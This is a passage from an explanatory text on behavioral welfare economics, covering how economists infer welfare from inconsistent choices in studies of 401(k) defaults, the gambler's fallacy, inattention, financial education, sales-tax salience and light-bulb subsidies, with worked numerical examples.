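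He also thinks researchers can often find settings without the distortion. Where the order of a list distorts choices, he suggests stopping people from skipping items, or placing two options on a screen so that neither position has an advantage. People's choices in these settings could reveal what they want without a complete theory of how they read lists.

### The 401(k) study

How much P\* leaves unranked depends on the case. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2011) applies P\* to a decision where the frame seems to matter a great deal. A 401(k) is an American retirement account to which a worker contributes part of her pay, often with a matching contribution from her employer. Many plans have a default contribution rate, which applies unless she chooses another. Changing the default greatly affects what people contribute, although they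 can opt out.

The researchers used data on newly eligible workers at a chemical company, an insurer and a food company. Each company had changed its default without otherwise changing the plan significantly. The chemical company used defaults of 3 and 6 percent of pay, the insurer 0, 3 and 6 percent, and the food company 3 and 4 percent. All three matched contributions up to 6 percent of pay, the chemical company dollar for dollar and the others at 50 cents on the dollar.

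They estimated two quantities from workers' contributions. The first is how strongly people respond to the match, which they inferred from the large number who contribute exactly 6 percent because the match stops there. The second is how large a gain people will give up to avoid opting out, which they inferred from the large number who stay exactly at the default, given how much workers seem to value contributing.

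About 40 percent of workers behaved as if opting out cost them nothing. Among the rest, the apparent cost for someone earning $40,000 a year averaged more than $3,200, with a median above $2,200. It is hard to believe that anyone would pay thousands of dollars to avoid filling in a form. The researchers therefore considered several psychological explanations and worked out what each implied about choices in other frames.

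One explanation is present bias. A worker may find the form a nuisance when she has to fill it in now, yet gladly commit today to filling it in tomorrow. Her choice in the moment then conflicts with the choice she would make in advance. If both choices count, an economist gets a lower and an upper bound on how much each default is worth.

These bounds mostly differed by less than half a percent of income, even though the cost of the form is thousands of dollars in one frame and perhaps $30 in the other. To see why, suppose Ann acts as if the form costs her $20 and Bob acts as if it costs him $3,000. Ann opts out and Bob stays with the default. Since Bob never fills in the form, its cost to him doesn't enter the calculation, and the two frames differ only on Ann's $20.

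On this account, the best default for all three companies was 6 percent, the point at which the match stops, whether judged by the choices workers would make in advance or by those they make in the moment. Setting the default there rather than at zero was worth 0.32 to 0.99 percent of earnings judged by the advance choices, and 0.61 to 2.29 percent judged by the choices in the moment. For someone earning $40,000, the gain ranges from about $130 to $920 across the two frames.

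The agreement disappears if workers make the decision in advance. Bob would commit himself to filling in the form, and it would matter a lot whether his effort costs him $30 or $3,000. The researchers found that the bounds could then differ by as much as 4 percent of earnings. Letting people commit themselves, which many economists recommend for present bias, would make it harder to say whether they were better off.

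The researchers think the most plausible explanation is anchoring, in which the default pulls a worker's idea of the right contribution toward itself. With anchoring in the model, the average apparent cost of opting out fell to a believable $54 for a worker earning $40,000. Present bias could lower the cost that far only if people gave future consequences about 1 percent of the weight they give the present, and the researchers doubt this is the main explanation.

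But anchoring makes the choices people make under different frames conflict about nearly everything. In a simulation of the chemical company's plan without a match, raising the default from 0 to 15 percent left workers worse off by 2.35 percent of income when judged by the choices they would make under the lowest anchor, and better off by 2.89 percent when judged by their choices under the highest. If all the choices count, P\* ranks no default above any other.

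An economist can avoid this result by counting only choices made in a neutral frame with no default, such as when a company requires every new employee to choose a contribution rate. Judged by those choices, the default made little difference to workers on average. With the match in place, a default of zero cost them between 0.15 and 0.39 percent of earnings compared with the best default. Higher defaults also cost employers and the government money, though the researchers did not measure how much. They concluded that the default should be zero in this case.

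| Explanation and choices that count | Disagreement between frames | Best default, with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias, counting choices in the moment and in advance | Mostly under 0.5% of income | 6% |
| Anchoring, counting choices under every anchor | More than 5% of income in one comparison | No default ranks above another |
| Anchoring, counting only choices without an anchor | None | 0%, once costs to others count |

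To count only choices made in the neutral frame, we would need evidence that the other choices were mistakes. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that workers may, for example, mistake the default for useful information about how much to save. If workers understand that the default isn't advice and it still changes what they want, Bernheim's test gives no reason to exclude their choices.

In his 2016 article, Bernheim cites the study to show that economists can reach useful conclusions without deciding which preferences are the true ones. That is correct if the explanation is present bias. On the explanation he and his coauthors favor, however, whether the analysis supports a default of zero or gives no answer depends on which choices count. The study also used a model to infer what workers would do in frames nobody had observed, so it required some of the assumptions about behavior that P\*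 was meant to avoid.

### How complete P\* is in other data

Bouacida and Martin (2017), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, relied much less on a model to test the complaint that P\* leaves too much unranked. They counted how many pairs of options P\* still ranked for people whose choices conflicted, without removing any choices as mistakes.

One set of data came from an experiment that Manzini and Mariotti had run with 102 students, who chose among plans for receiving €48 in installments over nine months. The plans came in two groups of four, and each student chose from every possible menu within each group, making 22 choices in all. The choices of 54 students conflicted. For these students, P\* ranked an average of 80 percent of the pairs. It left only one pair unranked for about half of them, but it ranked half the pairs or fewer for 9 percent.

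The other data set covered ten years of grocery purchases by 1,190 people living alone. Bouacida and Martin combined each person's purchases into 120 monthly baskets, which form 7,140 pairs. They treated a person as choosing one basket over another if, at the prices in the month she bought it, she could have afforded the other. Everyone made some conflicting choices, but P\* still ranked an average of 99.1 percent of the pairs.

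The proof that P\* has no cycles assumes that a person has chosen from every menu. The students met this assumption, so P\* could not contain cycles for them. The shoppers in the grocery data had chosen only from the budgets and prices they faced, and P\* contained cycles for 21 percent of them.

These results suggest that P\* can give precise answers in ordinary data, but neither dataset was a severe test of framing. The students faced each menu once, so the data don't show whether they would have chosen differently if the same plans had been presented in another way. Each grocery basket came from a single month, so there were at most two occasions on which the choices between any two baskets could conflict. More choices in more frames could only have reduced the number of pairs that P\* ranked.

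A nearly complete ranking can still be inaccurate. If the man in the cafeteria overlooks the soup every day for ten years, his choices will never conflict, and P\* will rank pizza above soup.

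## Inferring beliefs and preferences together from a model of the error

P\* can't show whether the man in the cafeteria is making a mistake, because his choices never conflict. An economist who suspects that he overlooks the soup could write down a model of how he chooses. For example, he may notice only some of the dishes and take his favorite among them. If the model is right, and she can work out what he noticed, she can infer his tastes from his lunches. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim calls this approach behavioral revealed preference. The economist specifies how preferences, beliefs and errors together produce choices, then solves for the preferences that would have produced the choices she observed.

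Economists increasingly model both people's welfare and the forces, such as false beliefs, that lead them to make unwise decisions. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes this work.

The models need strong assumptions. Bernheim says that an economist has to decide what people care about, whether each person has one set of preferences or several, and how those preferences lead to choices. In the cafeteria, she might assume that the man cares only about what he eats, has one ranking of dishes, and picks the best dish he notices, though his receipts don't confirm any of these assumptions.

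### A bet on a coin

In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), the economists Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin give the example of Fiona, who commits the gambler's fallacy by thinking that tails is "due" after a run of heads. They first find bets that reveal what she believes, then compare her beliefs with the true probabilities, and finally look for a theory of her error that also explains her other choices. The prices and some of the odds below are invented.

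Fiona has just watched a fair coin land heads six times. An experimenter offers her a choice of two bets on the next flip. A bet on tails pays $1 with probability 0.48 if the coin lands tails, and a bet on heads pays $1 with probability 0.52 if it lands heads. She bets on tails.

Her attitude to risk doesn't matter here, because both bets have the same prize and she only has to want the better chance of winning it. With a fair coin, the heads bet wins with probability 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26 and the tails bet with probability 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. She must therefore think that tails is more likely than heads. By varying the odds, the experimenter can find the point at which she switches. Suppose she is indifferent when the tails bet pays with probability 0.45 and the heads bet with probability 0.55. If p is her probability of tails, then

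p × 0.45 = (1 − p) × 0.55

so p = 0.55. The true probability is 0.5.

The experimenter now gives her a ticket that pays $100 if the next flip is heads and nothing if tails, and asks for the lowest price she would sell it for. He repeats both exercises when she has seen no flips and when she has seen six tails.

| What Fiona has seen | Her probability of heads, from the $1 bets | Her price for the $100 ticket |
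|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.50 | $25.00 |
| Six heads | 0.45 | $20.25 |
| Six tails | 0.55 | $30.25 |

If Fiona maximizes expected utility and thinks about the ticket separately from the rest of her money, her price is the sum whose utility equals her probability of heads times the utility of $100. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $100 at 10, then $25 has a utility of 5, $20.25 has 4.5 and $30.25 has 5.5. Each utility is the square root of the number of dollars, so she dislikes risk. Even when she thinks the coin is fair, she will sell a ticket worth $50 on average for $25.

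Fiona's friend Giles doesn't commit the fallacy and has the same attitude to risk, so he would ask $25 every time. An economist who assumed that Fiona also thought the coin was fair would have to conclude that $20.25, $25 and $30.25 all have the same utility for her, which makes no sense for someone who likes money. Once the economist allows for her error, her preferences are as consistent as Giles's.

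Knowing the error also helps an economist interpret other choices. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Köszegi and Rabin describe someone with the gambler's fallacy who has seen three heads and so thinks tails is more likely. She prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side she thinks more likely, so she must like oranges better than apples. An economist who explained her bets by a taste for betting on tails could not conclude this.

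The model also shows when more attractive options would make her worse off. After three heads, she takes a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, worth $102.50 on average, over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, worth $105. If she had to bet on a new coin instead, with slightly smaller prizes, she would take $120 on heads and $89 on tails, worth $104.50. She might well ask for the old coin even though she would do better on average with the new one.

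### What fails without the assumptions

The first exercise assumes that Fiona doesn't care which side lands. Suppose she knows the coin is fair but will also win some money from a friend if it lands heads. She will be richer in that case, so an extra dollar might be worth 9 units of utility to her on heads and 11 on tails. When the tails bet pays with probability 0.45 and the heads bet with probability 0.55, the two are equally good for her:

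0.5 × 0.45 × 11 = 0.5 × 0.55 × 9

She switches at the same point as a woman who thinks tails is due. We can learn from the bets only the combined effect of how likely she thinks each side is and how much she values money if that side comes up. Köszegi and Rabin acknowledge this problem. For instance, an investor with money in stocks may bet on a crash because she would need the money then, even if she doesn't expect one.

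Another possible explanation is that Fiona enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads. Köszegi and Rabin consider this preference "wacky" but admit that it fits her bets. They reply that ordinary revealed preference relies on untestable assumptions too. A woman who always shares when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid guilt and be happier if nobody asked, and her choices would be the same either way. This reply is fair, but some untestable assumptions are much safer than others. Hardly anyone cares how a stranger's coin lands, but many shoppers care about brands, so it is safer to assume indifference in Fiona's case than in theirs.

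The other assumption is that the coin is fair. Without it, we can still infer from her bets that Fiona gives tails a probability of 0.55, but we can't say that she is wrong. Noor and Payró (2026) separate the belief from the error in *A Subjective Theory of Belief in the Gambler's Fallacy*, where their definition of a belief that runs will reverse doesn't assume any true random process. In *Belief in Mean Reversion and the Law of Small Numbers*, also from 2026, they represent a person with this belief as acting as if the coin's bias changed to correct itself. Someone could build a machine that produces flips like that, and Fiona might be right about it.

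If the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, six heads are evidence that it favors heads. Someone who initially thought every bias equally likely should now give heads a probability of 7/8, so even Giles's 0.5 would be too low. It also matters whether Fiona knows that the coin is fair. If someone she had good reason to trust told her that tails become more likely after a run of heads, her belief would be false, but she would not have committed the gambler's fallacy.

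### When two models fit the same choices

Even when a model predicts every choice correctly, economists may disagree about which part of it represents the person's welfare. Bernheim imagines people who choose the option x from a menu X by this rule:

choose the x with the highest s(x) among the options for which u(x) > t(X)

Here s and u each give every option a number, and t sets a threshold for the menu. Suppose a cafeteria serves three dishes and the threshold is 4.

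| Dish | s | u |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 9 | 5 |
| Soup | 4 | 8 |
| Toast | 6 | 2 |

Toast doesn't reach the threshold, and pizza has a higher s than soup, so the customer takes pizza. Norman, now an economist, reads s as salience (how much a dish stands out) and u as utility. He thinks the customer takes the most eye-catching dish that is good enough, and would be better off with soup. Norma reads u as salience and s as utility. She thinks the customer doesn't notice the toast and picks his favorite of the other two, so pizza is best for him. Their daughter Felicity thinks both functions are preferences and the customer struggles to reconcile them.

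Observing more lunches can't settle this, because all three use the same rule and will always predict the same choice. Norman and Norma might agree to ask customers how satisfied they are and see whether the answers correlate with s or u. Bernheim expects the answers to correlate with both, since attractive options also tend to stand out. Tracking the customers' eyes might show which function correlates with attention, but people may also look longer at food they like.

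*Rationalizations and Mistakes* (Goldin and Reck 2018) discusses a similar ambiguity in models that explain odd behavior by a cost of choosing. The cost may be a real loss to the person, or it may only describe her behavior. Suppose a worker keeps a default pension plan although another would be worth $500 more to her. An economist can fit this choice by assuming that switching costs her $600. If switching would really be that bad for her, she is right to stay. If the $600 only describes her inertia, staying costs her up to $500.

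In other cases the economist can identify the mistake but not its cause. Köszegi and Rabin would have people bet small sums on what they themselves will do later. A woman who always bets that she will exercise, and always watches television instead, has mispredicted her own behavior. (If she sometimes exercises, the bet may be a deliberate incentive, and they have found no way to recover her belief.)

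They then consider a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anesthetics and would commit herself to doing so, but asks for them when the time comes. She may have failed to imagine the pain, in which case her later choice is better for her. Or she may want a natural birth and lack the self-control to go through with it, in which case her earlier choice is better. Both explanations fit the same mistaken prediction but have opposite implications for welfare.

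Köszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other choices for which rival theories make different predictions. Bernheim is less hopeful, because behavioral economists rarely abandon a theory. If it fails in a new setting, they can adjust it or say that something else also affected the choices there. He mentions the claim that taxi drivers stop work early on good days because they aim for a target income. The underlying theory, that people judge outcomes against a reference point, predicts this only if the target is for income and not leisure, and if drivers think about each day separately.

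An economist can sometimes use a model to detect an error in choices that are perfectly consistent. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, describe a man who gets 1 unit of utility from drinking but loses 2 from being drunk. He takes his state of mind as given when he chooses, so drinking always seems 1 unit better. He drinks and ends up with −1, when staying sober would have given him 0. Dalton and Ghosal show that choices alone can reveal such an error, but only when an economist can observe them in two different scenarios and certain other conditions hold.

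### Separating the headache shoppers

Köszegi and Rabin's method works less easily for the headache pills, because the shopper may care about the brand itself. If q is her probability that the generic works and t is the dollar value of her taste for the brand, the most she will pay extra for the brand is

10 × (0.9 − q) + t

Suppose that price experiments put this at $3.

To separate belief from taste, the economist could ask the shopper how often she thinks the generic works. If she says 0.6, her belief explains the whole $3 and t is 0. If she says 0.9, t is $3. If she says 0.75, belief and taste each account for $1.50. These figures assume that relief is worth $10 to her and that she acts on the belief she states. A bet could give her a reason to answer carefully, but it should be on whether the pill will cure a stranger's headache, because she may value the prize differently when her own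 head still hurts.

The economist could also tell her that the two pills work equally well and see what she will pay. If she believes this, q rises to 0.9 and only t can explain any extra she pays. The shopper with a false belief would pay nothing extra, and the one who likes the brand would still pay $3. The test fails if the shopper distrusts the information, or if hearing it changes what she likes about the brand.

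Offering both pills in plain packets wouldn't show whether a shopper pays more for the brand because she has a false belief about the generic or because she likes the familiar box. If she can't tell which pill is which, neither gives her a reason to pay more. She would still have a reason only if she prefers the pill itself, for example because its coating makes it easier to swallow.

| Why she pays up to $3 extra | Chance she gives the generic | Extra she pays once she knows the facts | Extra she pays for the brand's pill in a plain packet, after trying both |
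|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the generic works less often | 0.6 | $0 | $0 |
| She likes the box | 0.9 | $3 | $0 |
| She likes the coating | 0.9 | $3 | $3 |

Plain packets therefore separate the two kinds of taste, and either of the other tests separates taste from false belief. But a regular buyer might recognize the brand by its coating, and then her belief about the generic would affect her choice again.

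### Recovering preferences when people overlook options

Without some restriction on what people notice, their choices reveal nothing about their preferences. Suppose a customer takes pizza on 70 percent of days and soup on the rest. Whichever he prefers, we can always say that he noticed only the pizza on the days he took pizza and only the soup on the others. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) makes this point and adds a monotonicity restriction, which limits how irregular attention can be. In simulated data that satisfied the restriction, the method ruled out many incorrect rankings and recovered a substantial part of the true one, even from few choices.

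Freer and Nosratabadi assume that a person notices at least two options, which helps partly by letting us combine uncertain clues. Suppose a customer chooses pizza from a menu of pizza, soup and toast. If he noticed at least two dishes, he prefers pizza to soup or to toast, but we don't know which. If he also chooses soup from a menu of only soup and toast, he must have noticed both, so he prefers soup to toast. It follows that he prefers pizza to toast, either directly or because he prefers pizza to soup and soup to toast. We still can't rank pizza and soup.

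With the assumption that each person notices at least two options, the method recovered an average of 9 of the 45 comparisons per person in the experimental data, about a third of what full attention would have given. Adding this minimum ruled out fewer than 1 percent of the subjects whose choices had fitted the model without it. The method also assumes that each person has a single fixed ranking, and that removing an option they hadn't noticed doesn't change what they notice. Someone who notices only one option but chooses consistently will usually fit the model too, so a good fit doesn't prove that people compare at least two.

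Economists can also infer preferences from how purchases vary with price. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, studies people who ignore a good when its price is above a personal threshold. He assumes that they all have the same income and preferences, that they choose between this good and a free alternative, and that everyone notices free goods. If some people pay attention at every price, the lowest price at which nobody buys is what the good is worth to each person. The economist needs data on purchases across a wide range of prices, but no surveys or experiments.

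As an invented example, suppose 60 percent of people buy a good at $4, 40 percent at $6 and nobody at $10, with demand falling steadily in between. On Patel's model, the good is worth $10 to everyone, and those who don't buy haven't considered it. A standard economist would say that everyone considers it, but their valuations are spread evenly from nothing to $10. Both explanations fit the sales perfectly.

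The two economists differ over how much a price rise from $4 to $6 hurts. Both agree that the 40 percent who keep buying lose $2 each. On the standard account, the 20 percent who stop buying valued the good at between $4 and $6, so they lose $1 each on average. On Patel's account, the good is worth $10 to each of them and used to cost $4, so they lose $6 each. Averaged over the whole population, the loss is $1 on the standard account and $2 on Patel's.

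Patel proves that his model can reproduce any data generated by a standard model in which tastes vary and a dollar has the same value at every income. When both models fit the data, the standard model gives smaller losses. His method therefore measures welfare correctly only if people have the same tastes, which he admits is unlikely. *Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) cites Allen's related result that inattention can be indistinguishable from full attention when the observed features that affect people's valuations vary only within limits.

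### What a planner can learn from a mixed population

A government usually has to choose a policy for many people, who differ in their tastes and in how well they choose. In *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, Manski and Sheshinski (2023) ask when a planner should require everyone to take the same option. They assume that people have stable preferences and that the planner can compare and add up their utilities. The loss from letting people choose depends on how often they pick each inferior option, multiplied by how much worse that option is for them. If people's choices are unrelated to their preferences, requiring the option with the best average result is at least as good as letting them choose.

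In most cases the planner has to know how rational people are, and their choices may not tell her. Suppose there are two treatments, A and B. Each patient gets 10 units of utility from the treatment that suits him and nothing from the other. The planner sees 65 percent of patients choose A, which fits both of these populations:

| | Everyone chooses well | Half choose well, half at random |
|---|---|---|
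| Patients whom A suits | 65% | 80% |
| Patients who choose A | 65% | 65% |
| Average utility if patients choose | 10 | 7.5 |
| Average utility if everyone must take A | 6.5 | 8 |

Requiring A would greatly harm the first population and slightly help the second. The planner needs evidence about how often each treatment works or how well patients choose.

Manski and Sheshinski also cite a result for a planner who knows how often each treatment works but nothing about how patients choose. If treatment A would help 60 percent of patients and treatment B would help 50 percent, at least 10 percent would benefit from either one. Free choice could therefore help as few as 10 percent, if everyone chose the worse treatment, or as many as 100 percent, if everyone chose the better one and each patient could be helped by at least one. Requiring A would help 60 percent, so the planner can't tell whether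 that is better than free choice. The range is narrower when both treatments nearly always work or both nearly always fail.

It is also not enough to know how far people's beliefs are from the truth. Suppose a doctor should operate if the chance of disease is above 30 percent. If the true chance is 50 percent and she thinks it is 90 percent, she still makes the right decision. If the true chance is 31 percent and she thinks it is 29 percent, she makes the wrong one. Manski and Sheshinski therefore want economists to stop relying on convenient assumptions to claim they have found the best policy, and to treat the planner as someone who must also decide with limited knowledge.

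Their widest ranges allow for patients who choose the worse treatment every time, which is hard to believe of most people. If the planner can assume only that patients choose no worse than a coin toss would, free choice must help at least 55 percent, the average of 60 and 50. Compared with requiring A, free choice would then help at most 5 fewer patients out of every 100, and could help up to 40 more.

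## Measuring what mistaken choices cost

Manski and Sheshinski's planner can't decide between free choice and a requirement without knowing how much people lose by choosing for themselves. She can't learn this by counting false beliefs, because some of them do no harm, like Norma's when she takes the right box for the wrong reason.

Economists measure the cost of a mistake in dollars by comparing what a person chose with what she would have chosen if she had understood the options. They rarely observe that informed choice, so they use a substitute, such as her choice when given a plainer description of the same option, her choice after she is told the facts, or an expert's choice. They don't need a substitute if one option is worse than another in every respect.

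### Two descriptions of one investment

Bernheim illustrates the comparison of descriptions with two assets. One is $10 invested for 15 days at 6 percent a day, compounded daily. The other is a promise of $24 in 15 days. Apart from rounding, they are the same:

$10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ $24

Suppose Norman values a dollar in 15 days at 75 cents today (an invented figure). He will pay up to 0.75 × $24 = $18 for the plain promise. But he doesn't understand compounding, so he thinks the other asset will earn 60 cents a day for 15 days and expects to receive $19. He will pay at most 0.75 × $19 = $14.25 for it.

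This error costs him money only when the price of the compound asset is between $14.25 and $18, where he turns down something he would want if he understood it. At lower prices he buys it, as he should, and at higher prices he is right not to. At a price of $16 he loses $18 − $16 = $2. His loss is largest, at almost $3.75, when the price is just over $14.25.

Write s for the most a person will pay under the simple description and c for the most he will pay under the complex one. Then

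largest loss = |s − c|

To find the expected loss, we have to know what prices he is likely to face. Suppose every price from $0 to $24 is equally likely. The chance that the price falls in the range where he errs is 3.75/24, or about 16 percent, and his average loss within that range is half of $3.75. Multiplying the two gives about $0.29. In general, if prices are spread evenly from zero to M,

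expected loss = (s − c)² / 2M

The same formulas apply to someone who overestimates growth. If he would pay $20 for the compound asset, he mistakenly buys it at prices between $18 and $20. He loses at most $2, and his expected loss is 2²/48, or about 8 cents. Because the expected loss is proportional to the square of the error, halving the error cuts it to a quarter.

### A course on compound interest

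Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, used this method to test whether teaching people about compound interest improves their choices. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and analyzed answers from 803 of them.

In a 2014 experiment, one group watched a video on compound interest, taken almost word for word from a popular investment guide. A control group watched a video on index funds. In 2018 the researchers ran a similar experiment but added six practice problems. If a participant's answer matched simple interest, the program explained the error and suggested how to begin again. This time the control group studied diversification, also with practice problems.

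After the lesson, each participant put a present value on ten future payments, each described in two ways. For example, one question offered $20 in 72 days, and another offered the proceeds of $10 invested for 72 days at 1 percent a day. The researchers shuffled the questions and didn't tell participants that they came in matching pairs. Participants then took a short test on compound interest. They knew that one of their decisions, or their test score, would determine part of their pay.

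| | 2014, control | 2014, video | 2018, control | 2018, video and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions answered correctly | 39% | 68% | 37% | 69% |
| Average value of a future dollar, described as compound interest | 59¢ | 73¢ | 60¢ | 75¢ |
| Average gap between the two valuations | 24¢ | 23¢ | 26¢ | 19¢ |

By the usual measures of success, in the top two rows, the two courses worked equally well. People learned the material and put a higher value on investments that people tend to undervalue. The bottom row shows the largest loss a person could suffer per dollar of future payment. That loss fell only when the course included practice. In 2018 the course removed more than a quarter of it, while the small change in 2014 could easily have been chance.

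### Why better test scores did not mean better choices

The video without practice raised people's valuations whether they were too low or too high. About 60 percent of the control group's valuations were too low, so a general increase helped many people and hurt many others.

Suppose the plain promise of $24 is worth $18 to both Norman and Olga. For the compound version, Norman would pay $14.25 and Olga $21, so their errors are $3.75 and $3. A rousing video raises what each will pay by $3. Norman now offers $17.25, an error of only 75 cents, but Olga offers $24, an error of $6. The average valuation has risen by $3, as advocates of financial education would hope, but the errors still add up to $6.75. Norman and Olga's combined expected loss has grown from about 48 cents to 76 cents because Olga's error is now so large.

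In the 2014 experiment, Ambuehl and colleagues made two shorter videos to find out what was changing people's valuations. Both began with a basic explanation of compounding. One then taught the rule of 72, which estimates how long money takes to double as 72 divided by the percentage interest rate. The other left out the rule but kept the rhetoric, including stories of small sums that grew into fortunes and a remark attributed to Einstein that compound interest is the most powerful force in the universe.

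| Video | Test score, out of 5 | Value of a future dollar, described as compound interest | Gap between the two valuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0 | 59¢ | 24¢ |
| Rule of 72, no rhetoric | 3.2 | 63¢ | 22¢ |
| Rhetoric, no rule of 72 | 2.5 | 78¢ | 20¢ |
| Full video | 3.4 | 73¢ | 23¢ |

People who learned the rule did much better on the test, but their valuations were not reliably different from the control group's. The rhetoric taught viewers little but raised their valuations a lot. It also reduced the average gap somewhat. The researchers attributed this to luck, because more people had started too low than too high. The full video therefore improved test scores mainly through its content and changed behavior mainly through its rhetoric. Viewers knew more about compounding but didn't use that knowledge to value the investments.

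Practice seems to have connected the two. In 2018 the course raised the valuations of people who would have underestimated growth and left the others about where they were. It also had the unintended effect of raising the value people put on a dollar promised plainly, with no compounding, by 7 or 8 cents. Perhaps they were thinking more carefully about the future in general. The researchers corrected for this by dividing each gap by the valuation of the plain promise, and the average gap still fell from about 38 percent to 25 percent.

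### When the plain choice may also be wrong

The method treats a person's valuation of the plain promise as correct, which is debatable. Participants in the control groups valued a dollar paid in 72 days at about 70 cents, a very heavy discount. Some may have been impatient in a way they would not endorse, and others may have doubted that the money would arrive, even though Bernheim promised in a video that it would.

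Ambuehl and colleagues reply that such errors often change the size of the measured loss without changing which course looks better. Suppose Norman values a future dollar at 75 cents only because he wrongly distrusts the experimenters. Without that distrust, he would value it at 90 cents and pay $21.60 for the plain promise and $17.10 for the compound asset. His largest loss would then be $4.50 instead of $3.75, but a course that halves his error about the final amount would halve both figures. A researcher unaware of his distrust would still measure the proportional reduction correctly. Ambuehl and colleagues prove that this holds approximately for a wide class of other errors, including present bias, provided those errors affect how much a person values future outcomes as a whole and not how they weigh one against another.

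Averages across people need more care. If those who misunderstand interest most also distrust the experimenters most, the averages give too little weight to the people with the most to gain. The researchers admit that ruling this out would be a strong assumption, since people with one bias tend to have others. They therefore divided participants into four groups by how much each participant valued plain promises. Within each group, the course with practice did better than the video alone.

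Measuring the effect of one error also requires deciding how to treat a person's other errors. Suppose a student underestimates compound interest and is also irrationally afraid of debt, so he refuses loans that are well worth taking. Teaching him about interest might make loans look even worse and leave him poorer, which could suggest that the government should keep him ignorant. Ambuehl and colleagues instead value a course on interest by what it would be worth to someone whose other errors had been corrected. They compare this to designing a satellite launcher, where the propulsion team assumes that the guidance team will do its job. This approach is sensible for long-term planning, but if nobody is going to cure the student's fear of debt, the course may still harm him, and the measure won't reflect that harm.

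Another worry is that people may take more care when more money is at stake. The researchers cite experiments in which stakes of a month's wages or more did little to reduce similar biases. They also cite a survey at the University of Southern California in which 58 percent of non-faculty staff had spent less than an hour deciding how much to save for retirement and where to invest the money. Bernheim adds that the aim is to learn whether a course helps, not to estimate what people lose on their actual pensions. If a course doesn't improve simple choices that depend directly on what it teaches, it is unlikely to improve complicated ones except by accident.

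### Taxes that stores leave off the price tag

Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft used a similar comparison in *Salience and Taxation* (2009). American stores usually post prices without sales tax and add it at the register. As Bernheim summarizes their main finding, people buy less when the posted price includes the tax. The total cost is the same either way, so whether the posted price includes the tax is a frame.

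Suppose a shopper will pay at most $11, including tax, for a hairbrush when the tag leaves out the tax, but only $10.50 when the tag includes it. The brush costs $10.70 with tax, so she buys it only when the tag leaves out the tax. Chetty, Looney and Kroft judge welfare by the choices people make when the tag includes the tax. On that view, the brush is worth $10.50 to her, and buying it leaves her 20 cents worse off.

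Bernheim objects that they assert this error without proving it. If she has a single fixed valuation of the brush, one of her two choices must be wrong, and he agrees that it would then be natural to attribute the mistake to the tag that hides the tax. But she may not have one, because seeing the tax might make her think about handing money to the government, and so about what else she could do with it. She would then have made two different judgments with the facts in view both times. If both count, the brush is worth somewhere between $10.50 and $11 to her, and nobody can say whether she loses by paying $10.70.

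Chetty, Looney and Kroft surveyed shoppers as they left a store and found that they knew about taxes that stores leave off the tag, so an economist can't answer Bernheim by saying that shoppers are unaware of them. The remaining possibility is that shoppers don't think of the tax when they pick something off the shelf, much as the pedestrian in London knows about British traffic but forgets it at the curb. That would be a characterization failure, and it is quite plausible, but Bernheim is right that it needs evidence. One could, for example, compare a tax with a store fee of the same size. If posting the fee reduces sales as much as posting the tax, a dislike of paying the government can't be the reason for the drop.

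Bernheim holds his own example to the same standard. The gap between Norman's two prices doesn't show by itself which one is wrong, so Bernheim would set aside the price of the compound asset only if Norman also failed a test on compound interest. The video experiment gives this approach some support, since people in the control groups answered fewer than two questions in five correctly. But it also suggests that passing a test proves little, because the people who learned the rule of 72 scored well and still misjudged the investments by 22 cents on the dollar.

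### Telling people the facts

An economist can't always restate an option in terms of everything the buyer cares about. A shopper comparing light bulbs cares about the price, the cost of electricity, the color of the light and how quickly the bulb brightens. A label can show only some of this. But the economist can give her the facts she is likely to have wrong and see whether she changes her mind.

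In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) measured what mistaken choices cost people buying light bulbs. Few people were buying compact fluorescent bulbs, although these use much less electricity than incandescent bulbs and could save them money. *The Lightbulb Paradox*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that promotes randomized experiments, lists 2,620 survey participants. Allcott and Taubinsky ran two randomized experiments. In one, they gave people information and observed how each person's choices changed.

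Observing each buyer twice shows how much the information is worth to them, and therefore which policies would help. In an invented example, four buyers choose between an incandescent bulb and a fluorescent bulb that costs $3 more.

| Buyer | Extra she will pay for the fluorescent before being told the facts | Extra she will pay afterwards | What she gains by having it, at $3 extra |
|---|---|---|---|
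| Alice | $4 | $6 | $3 |
| Beth | $2 | $5 | $2 |
| Carla | $1 | $2 | −$1 |
| Dora | −$3 | −$2 | −$5 |

All four underestimate the fluorescent bulb. Without intervention, only Alice buys it, and she gains $3. Beth should buy it too, so her mistake costs her $2. Carla and Dora would choose the incandescent even if their beliefs were correct, Dora because she hates fluorescent light.

A subsidy of $1.50 reduces the extra cost to $1.50 and leads Beth to switch. The total gain is $5 after subtracting the subsidy's cost to taxpayers. A subsidy of $2.50 also leads Carla to switch, though she is better off with the old bulb, and the total falls to $4. If the government bans incandescent bulbs, Dora has to switch to the fluorescent too, and the total is −$1, which is worse than doing nothing.

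In a working version of their paper, Allcott and Taubinsky (2013) concluded that moderate subsidies may raise welfare, but that a lack of information and attention does not by itself justify banning incandescent bulbs. Someone could still defend a ban on other grounds, such as pollution.

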